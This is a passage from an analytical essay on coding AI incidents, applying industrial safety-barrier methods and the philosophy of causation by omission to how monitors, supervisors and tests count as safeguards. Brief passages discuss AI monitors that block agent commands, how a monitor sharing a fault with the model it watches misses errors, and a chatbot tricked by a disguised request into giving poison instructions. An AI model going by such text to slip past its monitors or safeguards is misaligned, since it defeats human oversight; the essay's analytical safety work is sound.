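The word "planned" means that reducing risk is at least one purpose of the barrier, though not necessarily the main one. The main function of a pipe on an oil platform is to carry oil and gas, but the pipe also keeps them from escaping, and Sklet counts this as a barrier function. If a parked van stops the delivery robot by chance, the van is not a barrier, and whoever records the near miss should not suggest that a safeguard worked.

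Sklet also requires a successful barrier function to have a "direct and significant effect" on the undesired event or its consequences. A function with at most an indirect effect is a risk-influencing factor. His examples include the testing of gas detectors and the competence of a person who checks someone else's work. Neither stops a leak or a fire itself, but either may determine whether something else does.

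Sklet applies the definitions to a pipe that carries hydrocarbons. The pipe may leak because it corrodes or because workers assembled one of its joints badly. The leak may then cause a fire, and the fire may kill people. His diagram of this sequence has nine barriers:

- Condition monitoring and inspection can reveal corrosion.
- The workers' own checks, a third party's check and a leak test can reveal a bad joint.
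- Shutting down the process reduces the size of a leak.
- Disconnecting sources of ignition prevents a fire.
- A deluge system, which sprays large amounts of water, extinguishes a fire.
- Escape ways allow people to evacuate.

Corrosion and bad assembly can each start a leak. A broken deluge system may explain why a leak became a disaster, but it does not start the leak. CSETv0 lists assurance as a causative factor alongside specification and robustness, which is like listing the broken deluge system as a cause of the leak.

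### How well a barrier performs

Sklet recommends five attributes for describing a barrier's performance, although some of them don't apply to every barrier.

A barrier's *effectiveness* is its ability to perform its specified function under given conditions, and its *reliability* is its ability to do so when needed. An emergency valve that always closes but lets a little gas through is reliable but not fully effective. Gas detectors in the wrong part of a room are ineffective, even if they always give a signal when gas reaches them.

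*Response time* is the time from when a barrier should have been activated to when it fulfils its function. For a deluge system, it ends when the specified amount of water arrives, which may be well before the fire is out.

*Robustness* is the barrier's ability to keep working during the accident. In CSET's scheme, by contrast, a robustness failure concerns the system that the barrier protects people from. The fifth attribute, the *trigger*, is the event or condition that activates the barrier. Some barriers, such as walls, need no trigger, but a remote operator needs some sign of trouble before acting.

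These attributes distinguish several ways the operator could have failed to stop the robot. The glass may have been invisible on the camera, which would make the operator an ineffective barrier against that hazard. The operator may have been away from the desk, which is a lapse in reliability, or may have pressed the button too late. A first collision may have cut the radio link. Each of these failures needs a different remedy, but they would all fall under assurance in CSETv0.

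### Sorting the kinds of assurance

Sklet wrote about industrial plants, so applying his definitions to AI takes some judgement. His account of active barriers is the most useful starting point. An active barrier needs a way to detect a problem, decide what to do about it and act. Duijm and Markert give the example of a tank with an alarm, where the operator can respond to the alarm and prevent overfilling by pressing a button that closes a valve. The alarm is only part of the barrier, since it cannot prevent overfilling if nobody responds.

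On this basis, the activities that AI researchers group under assurance fall into different categories:

| Assurance measure | Category | What the classification depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that can stop the system | Barrier system | It can act before the harm occurs |
| Monitor that only alerts someone | Barrier element | A person or program must respond |
| Off-switch | Barrier element | Someone must notice the problem and decide to use it |
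| Human supervisor with the means to intervene | Barrier system | The supervisor can respond in time |
| Pre-release testing | Barrier system | A bad result can block the release |
| Interpretability | Usually a risk-influencing factor | It becomes an element if its readings can trigger a stop |

A program can read each command an AI agent issues and block the dangerous ones before they run. Such a program is a complete barrier system with the function "block command", because it detects, decides and acts. Its effectiveness depends on which dangerous commands it recognises. Its response time matters only if commands can run without waiting for its approval.

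A monitor that only sends alerts depends on someone or something else to respond. Duijm and Markert found the same gap in an earlier safety study of a hydrogen refuelling station, where some of the listed controls, such as hydrogen sensors, could only detect a problem. The designers still had to decide what should happen when the sensors found gas, such as shutting down all transfer operations. An AI company that has a dashboard of suspicious outputs, but nobody with the authority to act on it, has a barrier element but not a complete barrier.

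CSET's three invented assurance accidents went wrong at different points in this sequence. The tanker story failed at detection, the ambulance story at the decision and the autopilot story at the action. Arnold and Toner's definition mentions monitoring and control, which correspond roughly to detection and action. It doesn't obviously cover the ambulance dispatchers, who could see what the system was doing and could overrule it, but made the wrong decision.

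#### Human supervisors and response time

A person who can intervene is a barrier only against events that are slow enough for that person to act in time. In the toxic gas example, the site also had a movable water curtain, which a worker could set up to limit the spread of the cloud. De Dianous and Fiévez rejected it as a barrier because setting it up would take at least a few minutes, too long for that accident. They kept the automatic shutdown, which took 30 seconds, but noted that even 30 seconds of escaping gas would have serious consequences.

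The same reasoning applies to the robot's operator. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second. The operator needs two seconds to recognise an obstacle, the stop command takes half a second to arrive, and the robot takes another half-second to halt, for a total of three seconds. If the glass door becomes visible on the camera at six metres, the operator has four seconds and can prevent the collision. If it becomes visible at three metres, the operator has only two seconds and can't prevent the collision, however attentive they are.

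In the second case, the operator had too little time to respond, and so was never a barrier against this collision, even if the company's safety plan listed the operator as one. The collision would have happened whether or not the operator was paying attention. The CSETv0 definition of assurance covers both this operator and one who had time to act but was looking away. Comparing the time the operator needed to respond with the time available distinguishes the two cases, if the incident reports contain enough detail.

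#### Testing and interpretability

Pre-release testing resembles the leak test in Sklet's diagram, which can reveal a bad joint before it leaks. If a company has to fix any model that fails a safety test before releasing it, the test and that requirement together form a barrier system with the function "block release". If the company publishes the result and releases the model anyway, the test has not stopped anything. It may still help indirectly, for example by showing the supervisors which errors to expect.

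Interpretability usually works by improving other safeguards. A clear explanation of a model's decision may help a supervisor notice that the decision is wrong, but it doesn't reverse the decision. Duijm and Markert similarly distinguish an operator's action from what supports it, such as training, proper procedures and clearly presented information. Interpretability can become the detection element of a barrier if, for instance, a program continuously reads a model's internal activity and shuts the model down when it finds signs of deception. A research team that studies the same signs a month later doesn't directly affect the incident.

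"Assurance" therefore combines barrier systems, parts of barrier systems and factors that influence them. An assurance code on an incident may mean that a complete barrier failed, that an alert had no recipient or that the system was hard to understand. None of these is normally the initiating fault, but a safeguard can itself start an accident. Sklet acknowledges that installing barriers can introduce new hazards. If a collision monitor mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian and brakes hard on a motorway, its false alarm is the initiating fault, and an annotator would code it as a robustness failure.

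### Whether almost anything can be a barrier

Sklet records the objection that a definition as broad as his undermines the concept, because almost everything may count as a barrier. Practice gives the objection some support. He observes that the diagrams in one family of accident investigations seem to include nearly every organisational influence as a barrier. The International Union of Railways (UIC) also uses the word broadly in its *Classification of safety barriers to improve safety and interoperability* (2024), where examples include a locking pin, a dead-man's switch and the yellow line on a station platform. The line works only if passengers notice it and stay behind it, or if station staff intervene when they don't.

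He replies that analysts should distinguish a barrier, which can affect the accident sequence directly, from the factors that influence its performance. They should also state the barrier's function, which shows at what level it affects the accident. In the pipe example, the pipe's function is to keep hydrocarbons in, while inspection's function is to reveal corrosion so that someone can act on it before it causes a leak.

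Sklet's reply settles some cases better than others. Duijm and Markert agree with him that training is an influencing factor, but de Dianous and Fiévez treat training and procedures as a barrier against operator error and give them a level of confidence. Sklet's own examples are also hard to separate. He counts inspecting a pipe for corrosion as a barrier and testing a gas detector as an influencing factor, presumably because corrosion is part of the accident sequence and a broken detector is not. Yet both are checks that help only if someone makes a repair. By analogy, a regular audit of an AI model for defects could be a barrier, while an audit of the program that monitors the model would be an influencing factor, but two careful annotators could easily disagree about this.

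One of the pipe's functions is to keep hydrocarbons in, so a leak is both the start of the accident and the failure of a barrier. The same overlap occurs with a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose a user disguises a request for instructions to make a poison, and the chatbot answers it. An analyst who starts from the user's decision to misuse the chatbot will classify the refusal as a barrier that failed. An analyst who starts from the chatbot's behaviour will classify the incident as a robustness failure caused by an adversarial input. Both descriptions are legitimate, but they describe the same malfunction, so an annotator who records both has counted it twice.

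The objection shows that the concept has borderline cases, which a coding scheme would have to settle by convention. Most cases are clearer than the chatbot's. An operator's duty to stop a robot is plainly a safeguard, and the robot's failure to recognise a door is plainly a fault, whether or not training counts as a barrier. Some critics object more fundamentally that accidents are failures of control over a whole system, not chains of events with barriers between them.

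### Independence

Sklet's definition allows two barriers to depend on the same equipment, but other definitions are stricter. Sklet notes that an earlier CCPS book and the international standard IEC 61508 include independence in the definition of a protection layer, another term for a barrier. In its bow-tie book, CCPS says that a barrier must be effective, independent and auditable. It considers barriers independent if no significant common mode of failure would degrade two or more of them at once. IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the process industry, has requirements for preventing such failures. De Dianous and Fiévez add that analysts should examine whether a barrier is independent of the accident's causes and of the system that normally controls the process.

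The huge explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005 shows why this matters. A petrol tank overfilled, and the escaping fuel exploded. According to an accident map from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), the float in the tank's gauge had stuck repeatedly, and staff had resorted to timing the filling with alarm clocks. The tank's alarms relied on the same gauge, so they were effectively disabled too. A separate high-level switch should still have worked, but it was in the wrong position. According to a draft paper by Britain's pipeline operators' association, UKOPA (2008), the recommendation that followed was for sites of this type to have automatic overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from the gauge.

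A monitor that shares a fault with the system it watches will look better in tests than it performs in accidents. The fleet of delivery robots in the earlier example made 1,000 errors a year. The operators missed 100 of them, which led to 20 injuries. Now suppose that 200 of the errors involve glass that doesn't show up on the camera. The operators watch the same camera feed, so they miss all 200, along with a tenth of the other 800:

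200 + (0.1 × 800) = 280 missed errors

The bumper still fails in a fifth of these cases, so there are 56 injuries instead of 20, even though the operators are as attentive as before. The company measured how well they caught errors involving visible obstacles and assumed the result applied to all errors.

A monitor and the system it checks can share any of the three parts of an active barrier. At Buncefield, the gauge and the alarms shared a means of detection. When a second copy of a language model checks the first copy's answers, the two share a means of deciding, so a falsehood both learned in training will pass the check. In CSET's autopilot story, the pilots could act only through software that weakened their commands.

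People make independence especially hard to establish. In slides on a common method of analysing protection layers, Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory points out that operators both control a process and reduce its risks (HSL (2016)). They may also rely on the same sensor as the control system. A remote operator who sometimes steers the robot by hand cannot be an independent safeguard against their own steering mistakes.

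How an annotator records a shared fault depends on the definition of a barrier. Under Sklet's definition, the Buncefield alarms were part of a barrier that failed. Under CCPS's definition, alarms that depend on the gauge are not an independent barrier against a stuck gauge, so the tank was missing a barrier that its operators thought they had. The same alarms could still have protected the tank if a worker had forgotten to close a valve while the gauge was working, so an annotator has to judge independence separately for each initiating fault. Under either definition, listing the stuck gauge and the silent alarms as separate causes counts the same fault twice.

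## How accident investigation methods record failed and missing barriers

Most formal methods of accident investigation record the events that led to the harm separately from the barriers that didn't stop them. Sklet (2004), in *Comparison of some selected methods for accident investigation*, reviewed 14 widely used methods and found that most include an analysis of barriers. Investigators agree less about causes. Some refer to causal factors, others to contributing or determining factors, and the safety engineer Trevor Kletz recommended dropping the word "cause" and discussing what might have prevented the accident. His approach is sensible for finding improvements, but it doesn't distinguish a fault from a failed safeguard. For example, a better camera and a more attentive operator might each have kept the delivery robot from hitting the glass door.

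One of the simplest methods is barrier analysis, which Sklet takes from a US Department of Energy workbook. Investigators identify the hazard and its target, list the barriers between them, and work out how each one performed. A barrier may have failed, been in place but not used, or been missing when it should have existed. The ambulance dispatchers in CSET's invented accident were an unused barrier, since they could have overruled the software. Barrier analysis doesn't describe the sequence of events, so investigators use it to supplement other methods.

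### Tripod Beta

Tripod Beta combines the sequence of events and the barriers in one diagram. *Application of Tripod Incident Analysis in Aviation* (Carstens, Howard and colleagues, 2020) traces the method to research on human error that Shell funded at universities in Leiden and Manchester in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Investigators ask what happened, how it happened and why.

Investigators using the Tripod Beta method show what happened by drawing a "trio" of a hazard, an object and an event. The hazard acts on the object, and the event is the resulting change. Wolters Kluwer's *Tripod Beta*, a guide from the company that sells software for the method, describes the trio as an AND gate because the event requires both the hazard and the object. The hazard does not have to be a source of energy. It can be an economic crisis, for example, so the method can also represent harms such as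 a wrongly denied benefit.

To show how an accident happened, investigators record the barriers that should have kept the hazard away from the object it harmed. Some barriers act on the hazard and others protect the object. Investigators classify each one as failed, missing or effective. According to the Energy Institute's *What is Tripod Beta?*, they also record the barriers that worked in a near miss.

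For each failed barrier, investigators look for an immediate cause (the human act that defeated the barrier), a precondition that encouraged the act, and an underlying cause in the organisation.

A common teaching example is a worker who gets burned by hot pipework. Suppose that the worker was adjusting a valve, that the pipe had never had insulation at that point, and that the worker had taken off a pair of heat-resistant gloves. The diagram would contain the following entries:

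| Place in the diagram | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Hot pipework |
| Object | Worker |
| Event | Burn to the worker's hand |
| Barrier on the hazard's side | Insulation: missing |
| Barrier on the object's side | Gloves: failed |
| Immediate cause of the gloves' failure | The worker took them off |
| Precondition | The gloves were too bulky for the valve |
| Underlying cause | The company bought gloves without trying them on the job |

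The diagram shows one burn, one missing barrier and one failed barrier. The bulky gloves and the purchasing policy don't add to the number of failures, because they explain why the failed barrier didn't work.

The pipe in this example was supposed to be hot, so the hazard is not an initiating fault. If investigators apply the same pattern to the delivery robot, with the moving robot as the hazard and the injured person as the object, then the robot's vision system and its remote operator are both failed barriers, and the diagram doesn't show which was the fault and which was the safeguard. Investigators can avoid this by linking two trios of hazard, object and event. In the earlier trio, the glass door is the hazard, the vision system is the object, and the robot driving at the door is the event. That event becomes the hazard in the later trio, which ends with the injury. The robot's mistake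 is then classified as an event, and the operator as a failed barrier in the later trio.

It can be hard to judge whether a barrier is "missing", because the term implies that the barrier should have been there. The Joint Research Centre's *Notes on Tripod Analysis* describe a team that applied the method to the Buncefield explosion and marked sprinklers as missing in two places. One member then checked. Good practice did not call for a sprinkler in one of the places, and the explosion had presumably destroyed a sprinkler system in the other, so neither was a missing barrier. The team had inferred that the sprinklers were missing because none had helped.

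A full Tripod Beta analysis takes training and time, so few organisations could apply it to every minor event. The Energy Institute's *Download Tripod lite* offers a simplified form that an investigator can complete in as little as two hours. The form has drop-down menus for human behaviour, job factors and organisational factors, which let a company compare causes across many incidents and near misses. This format suits an incident database better than a detailed diagram of one accident does.

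### The Management Oversight and Risk Tree

William Johnson, a retired general manager of the US National Safety Council, developed the Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT) in the early 1970s for a predecessor of the US Department of Energy. The NRI Foundation, which maintains the method, says that a later manual distilled the 450-page main text into a 42-page set of questions. *MORT User's Manual* (Knox and Eicher, 1992) describes a logic diagram with more than 1,500 elements of an ideal safety programme. Investigators judge each relevant element adequate or "less than adequate" (LTA).

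The part of the diagram that covers the accident itself has separate boxes for the harmful energy or environmental condition, the barriers and controls, the vulnerable people or objects, and the events that led up to the accident. Another branch covers what Knox and Eicher call amelioration, such as rescue and medical care. The moving robot, the inattentive operator, the person behind the door and a late ambulance would each go in a different place on the diagram.

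Knox and Eicher write that "An accident can only occur if the barriers were LTA" (less than adequate). Investigators using MORT will therefore mark the barrier box deficient for every accident, just as nearly every harmful AI incident has a safeguard that didn't stop it. This matters little in MORT because investigators go on to more specific questions, such as whether the deficient barriers were meant to keep the hazard from reaching people or to keep people away from the hazard.

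The phrase "less than adequate" has the same weakness as "adequately" in CSETv0, since an investigator may infer from the accident alone that a barrier was inadequate. Knox and Eicher acknowledge that the judgement is partly subjective. They refer investigators to written criteria and recommend marking deficient elements red and adequate ones green, and leaving those without enough evidence blue. An investigator can then mark a known fault red and leave the monitoring blue if its quality is unknown, whereas CSETv0 has a single "unknown/unclear" value for the whole field.

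MORT also distinguishes an oversight from an assumed risk, which is a risk that the proper level of management has analysed and accepted. Suppose a company publishes machine translations without a reviewer. The lesson for the company depends on why the reviewer is missing. The missing reviewer is an assumed risk if managers estimated how often the program would insult someone and accepted that risk, and an oversight if nobody considered the question.

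The same deficiency may appear in several branches of the diagram, because Knox and Eicher would rather have investigators consider a hazard twice than overlook it. They also tell investigators not to worry about classifying barriers precisely, provided that they consider all of them. This is good advice for investigating a single accident, but the method was not meant for counting deficiencies across many accidents. Anyone who added up the red boxes from a hundred MORT diagrams would count some deficiencies more than once.

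### Svenson's accident evolution and barrier function model

The Swedish psychologist Ola Svenson developed the accident evolution and barrier function model, which places barriers between failures. As Sklet describes it, analysts fill in a chart with two columns of boxes, one for human systems and one for technical systems. Each box contains a failure, malfunction or error, and the boxes follow the order of events. Between any two successive boxes, a barrier function might have stopped the accident from developing further. For example, a computer might block a control and so prevent the operator's mistaken action in the next box. The chart shows both the barriers that worked and those that failed.

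An analyst would put the robot's failure to recognise the door in the technical column, followed by its collision with the door. It makes more sense to record the operator's inattention as a failed barrier function between those two boxes, because the robot's mistake didn't make the operator look away. An analyst might instead give the inattention a box in the human column, since it is a human failure, but recording it in both places would count one lapse twice.

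### Failure mode and effects analysis

Investigators use the methods above after something has gone wrong. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers instead list the ways in which a product or process could fail and score each one. Traditionally, they give three scores from 1 to 10:

- *Severity* is how bad the effect would be.
- *Occurrence* is how often the cause of the failure is likely to arise.
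- *Detection* is how likely the existing checks are to miss the problem, with 10 meaning that they will almost certainly miss it.

Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. Suppose engineers consider the possibility that the delivery robot's vision system doesn't recognise a glass door. They give it a 9 for severity because it could injure someone, a 4 for occurrence because few routes include glass doors, and a 7 for detection because their tests rarely include clear glass:

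9 × 4 × 7 = 252

The occurrence column describes the fault, and the detection column describes the checks that might catch it. Multiplying the scores loses this distinction. A minor failure with a severity of 4, an occurrence of 7 and a detection score of 9 also comes to 252, as do seven other combinations. The scores are also ranks, not measurements, so a failure with an occurrence of 8 does not necessarily happen twice as often as one with a 4. The product therefore lacks the clear meaning of a harm frequency calculated from real fault rates and probabilities.

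In 2019 the American and German car industry groups AIAG and VDA addressed these problems in a joint handbook. It replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority" of high, medium or low, which engineers look up in a table that gives the most weight to severity, then to occurrence and finally to detection. In the table for product designs, the glass door failure (9, 4, 7) has a high priority, while the minor failure (4, 7, 9) has a medium one. Engineers can't offset a severe and fairly common fault just by getting better at detecting it. If the robot's engineers improved their tests enough to lower the detection score from 7 to 2, the risk priority number would fall from 252 to 72, but the action priority would remain high.

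The handbook also separates two kinds of detection. In the analysis of a design, the detection score rates the tests that engineers run before release. In a new supplement on monitoring and system response, engineers score whether the vehicle or its driver can notice a fault on the road and respond in time. CSET's brief combined the two in its discussion of assurance, but a car company that follows the handbook scores them on different forms.

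### The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System

The psychologists Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann designed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) for coding large numbers of aviation accidents. It is therefore a closer model for an incident database than the methods for investigating single accidents. Carstens and colleagues list its four tiers:

| Tier | How it might apply to the delivery robot |
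|---|---|
| Organisational influences | The company cuts the budget for remote operators |
| Unsafe supervision | A manager gives one operator too many robots to watch |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | The operator is tired |
| Unsafe acts | The operator looks at the wrong screen |

The supervision tier of HFACS covers people who supervise other people. A remote operator supervises a machine, so the operator's inattention is an unsafe act, and only the manager's decision counts as unsafe supervision. The robot's failure to recognise the door does not belong in the table because HFACS covers only human factors, so investigators have to record technical faults separately.

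Coders normally assign several codes to an accident. In a study of more than 14,000 accidents involving private and other non-airline flights, skill errors were factors in about 80% of accidents, decision errors in about 30% and perception errors in about 10%. The percentages add up to about 120% because some accidents involved more than one kind of error.

Assigning multiple codes to an accident also lets researchers look for connections between the tiers. In a study reviewed by Carstens and colleagues, Li, Harris and Yu analysed 41 accidents and found statistically significant relationships between unsafe supervision, organisational influences and the preconditions for unsafe acts. Such a study requires knowing which codes occur together in each accident, which the published CSETv0 totals don't show.

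A supervision tier alone does not separate faults from failed safeguards. Daramola applied HFACS to 45 accidents in Nigeria and attributed many cases of inadequate supervision to a captain whose instructions or decisions led to the accident. In another case, a 1990 crash, a supervisor had not cross-checked the maintenance records. A captain's bad order can start an accident, while a missed cross-check leaves an existing fault undetected. The supervision tier covers both because it is defined by who was responsible, not by the failure's role in the sequence of events.

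### How often coders agree

A scheme with separate places for the fault and the safeguard helps only if different people put the same facts in the same places. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Correcting for chance matters most for codes that apply to nearly every record. If two coders each marked "a safeguard failed" on a random 95% of incidents, they would agree on about 90% of them (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905), but their kappa would be about zero.

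In *Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2001), Wiegmann and Shappell, who designed HFACS, used it to code 119 accidents and reported a kappa of 0.71, which is usually considered good agreement. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2016), Ergai and colleagues tested the system on 125 safety professionals who had just taken a two-day course. Each participant classified 95 causal factors, five for each of the system's 19 categories, and the researchers concluded that the system was reliable. However, the researchers had already extracted the causal factors from accident reports, so the participants didn't have to find them.

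Results in the field were worse. In *Evaluation of the HFACS-ADF safety classification system*, Olsen and Shorrock (2010) studied the Australian Defence Force's version of HFACS. In one of their three studies at an air traffic control unit, many coders classified the same two incident reports. Agreement was low in all three studies, for both broad and detailed categories, and the coders doubted that anyone could use the system consistently.

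These results don't necessarily conflict. Trained people can sort clearly stated causes into categories, but they agree much less when they must first decide what the causes were. Annotators of AI incidents face this harder task, usually with only press reports as evidence.

### Whether the method determines the findings

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) raised a more basic objection in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*. They examined eight accident investigation manuals and found that all used a similar model, in which accidents result from chains of events combined with hidden weaknesses. The causes that investigators find reflect the model they start with, and organisations then fix those causes. If the model leaves out a factor, investigators may never notice it and organisations may never fix it.

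The barrier methods are open to this objection. Sklet explains that Tripod assumes that organisational failures are the main factors in accidents. Its users look for an underlying organisational cause for every failed barrier, so the many organisational causes they find are weak evidence for this assumption. Wolters Kluwer also defines the immediate cause of a barrier's failure as a human act. If a monitoring program misses a new kind of attack, a Tripod user will search for the person whose decision explains the miss, and may pay less attention to the limits of the technology.

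Yang and Haugen (2014), in *A Fresh Look at Barriers from Alternative Perspectives on Risk*, use the example of the blowout preventer, which is supposed to seal an offshore well in an emergency. A Norwegian industry guideline requires a failure rate between 0.1% and 1% of the times it is needed. In 11 cases when someone activated the device on a deep-water rig, it brought the well under control only six times, a failure rate of 45%. Eleven cases are too few for a precise estimate, but this rate is far above the guideline's range. Yang and Haugen point out that the industry's risk analyses concentrate on technical systems, and that a barrier's performance in the analysis may differ greatly from its performance in practice.

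One of the two main answers from users of these methods is to apply several methods to the same accident. Sklet recommends this for complex accidents, and Yang and Haugen consider the different models complementary. They cite a blowout at Snorre A, a Norwegian oil platform, which researchers had analysed from several perspectives, each of which explained part of what happened. The team studying Buncefield at the Joint Research Centre's exercise also tried a second method. After using Tripod, it used CAST, which treats an accident as a failure of control, and found that CAST left much more room for recommendations about the organisation. The team member who recorded this was not sure of having applied CAST correctly.

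One argument for formal methods is that investigators without one also have assumptions, which are harder to see. Knox and Eicher argue that MORT protects investigators from their "pet theories" of accidents, and they allow investigators to add branches for situations the diagram doesn't cover. The Energy Institute objects that less structured techniques, such as repeatedly asking why something happened, depend heavily on the investigator's experience and produce inconsistent results.

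Both answers are more convincing for a major accident than for an incident database. A team investigating an explosion can spend months on it and compare several methods. Annotators working from a few news articles and one list of permitted values can't add an option when none fits. If the list includes missing assurance among the causative factors, they will record it as a cause, even if they would have called the same lapse a failed barrier on a Tripod diagram.

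## Whether an absent safeguard can be a cause

Annotators who list missing assurance among the causes of an incident treat an absence as a cause. Philosophers call this causation by omission, and they disagree about whether it exists. Their usual examples are unwatered plants and open fire doors, but the same questions apply to a missing monitor.

A simple model of a system with one safeguard is:

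harm = fault AND NOT safeguard

Here "safeguard" means one that works when needed, so "NOT safeguard" covers both a failed safeguard and a missing one. The formula gives four cases:

| Fault | Working safeguard | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes |

Under the but-for test, a factor is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If a harm happens only when there is a fault and no working safeguard, then either removing the fault or adding a working safeguard would prevent it. The fault and the absence of a safeguard therefore both pass the test. Since the test gives only a yes or a no, it can't show that one was more of a cause than the other.

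Most systems could have more than one safeguard. If n safeguards are absent and any one of them would have prevented the harm, the incident has n + 1 but-for causes: the fault and the n absences. The team that always coded missing assurance in the ten invented incidents counted one absence per incident. If it had counted nine per incident, missing assurance would have made up 90% of its labels.

The formula doesn't limit n to planned safeguards. A sticker on the glass door, a second operator or a passer-by who happened to grab the delivery robot would each have prevented the injury. The test does exclude safeguards that would have made no difference, such as an operator who had too little time to stop the robot.

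The but-for test also gives odd results when a system has more causes or safeguards than it needs to produce an outcome. Suppose low sun and a dirty lens were each enough to hide the door from the camera. Neither passes the test, because the other would have hidden the door anyway, but the operator's inattention does pass. Or suppose the operator and the bumper can each stop the robot. If both fail, an annotator who relies on the test will record each failure as a cause of the injury. If both work, the annotator will record neither as a cause of the person's safety, because the other would have been enough.

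In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2000) discusses a similar case, in which a fielder catches a ball heading towards a window, but there is a high, thick wall between the fielder and the window. People hesitate to say that the catch kept the window from breaking. Lewis thinks their answer depends on whether they take seriously the possibility that the ball would have cleared the wall or broken through it. Annotators coding a near miss have the same difficulty when an operator stops a robot that the bumper would probably have stopped.

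### Counting every absence

Lewis accepts that absences can be causes, as when a lack of food causes hunger, but he doesn't think an absence is a thing. "There was no food" is a true statement about what did not exist, and other facts can depend on its truth. He also accepts that absences cause far more than anyone would care to mention. For example, the absence of nerve gas in the air is keeping everyone alive. People leave out most of these causes because mentioning them would be irrelevant or misleading, or because everyone already knows about them.

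On this view, the operator's inattention and the absence of a sticker on the door were both causes of the injury. An annotator who records only the inattention has chosen which causes to mention. That is normal in conversation, where listeners can usually tell why a speaker mentioned one cause and not another. Someone reading a database years later can't tell whether the annotator considered the other absences, so annotators need a written rule for choosing which causes to record.

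McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, objects that Lewis misdescribes what people do. In her example, Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and the plant dies. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, didn't water it either. If asked, people would sincerely deny that Carlos had anything to do with the plant's death, not just leave him unmentioned. The rules of conversation may explain why people don't mention a truth, but they don't easily explain why people believe it is false.

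Lewis's theory might offer a way to rank causes, although he didn't use it to compare faults with missing safeguards. He replaced the simple but-for test with influence, which comes in degrees. One event influences another if changes in how, when or whether the first occurs would change how, when or whether the second occurs. Small changes in the robot's speed or angle would have changed the injury in many ways. Lewis writes that an absence can't vary in such detail because there is nothing there to vary. This suggests that the robot's movement influenced the injury more than the operator's inattention. However, the operator could have pressed the stop button at many moments, some early enough to make the injury milder, so it isn't clear that the ranking holds.

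### Counting none

In *Causing and Nothingness*, Beebee (2004) denies that absences cause anything. She holds that causation is a relation between events and that a failure to act is not an event. In one of her examples, Jones fails to close some fire doors, and most people would call this a cause of the fire. Brown, who lives on the other side of the city and has no connection with Jones, also didn't close the doors. Nobody would call his failure a cause, yet it passes the but-for test just as Jones's does.

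Beebee thinks people call an absence a cause when it is unusual or when it breaks a moral, legal or other norm. She accepts this as a description of how people talk, but not as an account of what causes what. Suppose a drug has a side effect that the manufacturer didn't warn about. Two people may disagree about whether the company should have foreseen it. If causation depended on norms, they would also have to disagree about whether the failure to warn caused the patients' illness, and no fact would settle the matter.

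She also considers a definition that avoids norms, under which an absence is a cause only if the missing event could easily have happened. One of her objections is that this excuses people who are consistently negligent. If a man never looks after his dog, the possibility of his taking it to the vet is remote, so his neglect would not count as a cause of its going blind. By the same reasoning, a company that never supervised its robots would count as causing fewer injuries through lack of supervision than one whose operators occasionally looked away. Beebee adds that any cut-off for what could "easily" have happened would be arbitrary.

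She still allows absences to explain events. An explanation gives information about how an event came about, and can do so without naming a cause. "Kennedy died because somebody shot him" is true and informative, although it doesn't identify the shot that killed him. Similarly, "the robot injured someone because the operator wasn't watching" is true even if the inattention didn't cause the injury.

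It is just as true that the injury happened because nobody put a sticker on the glass. Beebee distinguishes true explanations from adequate ones, and whether an explanation is adequate depends on why someone wants it. A court deciding whom to blame will want to know about the operator, while the building's manager may find the missing sticker more useful. A coding scheme that followed Beebee would leave missing assurance out of any field for causes. It could include missing assurance in a field for explanations, but it would have to state the field's purpose, or annotators could list every safeguard they could imagine.

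Several philosophers have resisted the claim that absences cause nothing. *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated* (2024) rejects a range of arguments for that claim, including arguments from physics and from the wish to avoid strange entities. Jonathan Schaffer, the best-known defender of what he calls negative causation, pointed out that many ordinary mechanisms work through absences. In many guns, pulling the trigger moves a catch that was holding back a spring. The shot depends on the absence of the catch, and it would be strange to deny that pulling the trigger caused the shot.

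Many safeguards work the same way. Some electric brakes, for example, have springs that press them on and an electromagnet that holds them off. If the delivery robot has such brakes, the operator's stop command cuts the current, and its absence lets the springs stop the wheels. Anyone who holds that absences never cause anything has to explain how the operator can cause the robot to stop. Beebee could reply that the stop command explains the halt without causing it, but few engineers would describe their brakes that way.

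### Counting what should have been there

McGrath argues that unless some causally relevant difference separates Barry from Carlos, either absences are never causes or they are causes far more often than common sense allows. She finds both options unacceptable, and tries several ways to distinguish the two cases before proposing her own.

One proposal is that an omission is a cause only if the person morally ought to have acted. This fails because an alarm clock that doesn't ring can make someone late, and alarm clocks have no moral duties. Another proposal is that an omission is a cause only if it was reasonable to expect the missing event. McGrath gives a counterexample in which Larry, a habitual liar, promises to water a plant so that he can watch it die. Nobody who knew Larry would expect him to keep his word, but his failure to water the plant is still a cause of its death.

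Her solution is that an omission causes an event if the missing action or occurrence was a "normal would-be preventer" of the event. It would have prevented the event, and it is what was supposed to prevent it according to some standard that applied to the situation. (She adds a clause for further effects: if the dead plant was a bug's food, Barry's omission also helped to cause the bug's death.)

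"Normal" here means what is supposed to happen, even if it often doesn't. An unreliable alarm clock is still supposed to ring on time. The standard may come from a promise, from the design of a device or from biology, as when a heart fails to pump. It can also come from habit. If a hiker waters a wild plant every week, then forgets and the plant dies, his forgetting is a cause of its death, although he had no duty to water it.

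The result for a missing monitor depends on what was supposed to happen:

- *Required:* A company assigns an operator to watch the robot, and the operator looks away. The inattention is a cause of the injury.
- *Promised:* A translation service tells customers that a person checks every text, but nobody does. The missing check is a cause of the insult that a customer receives.
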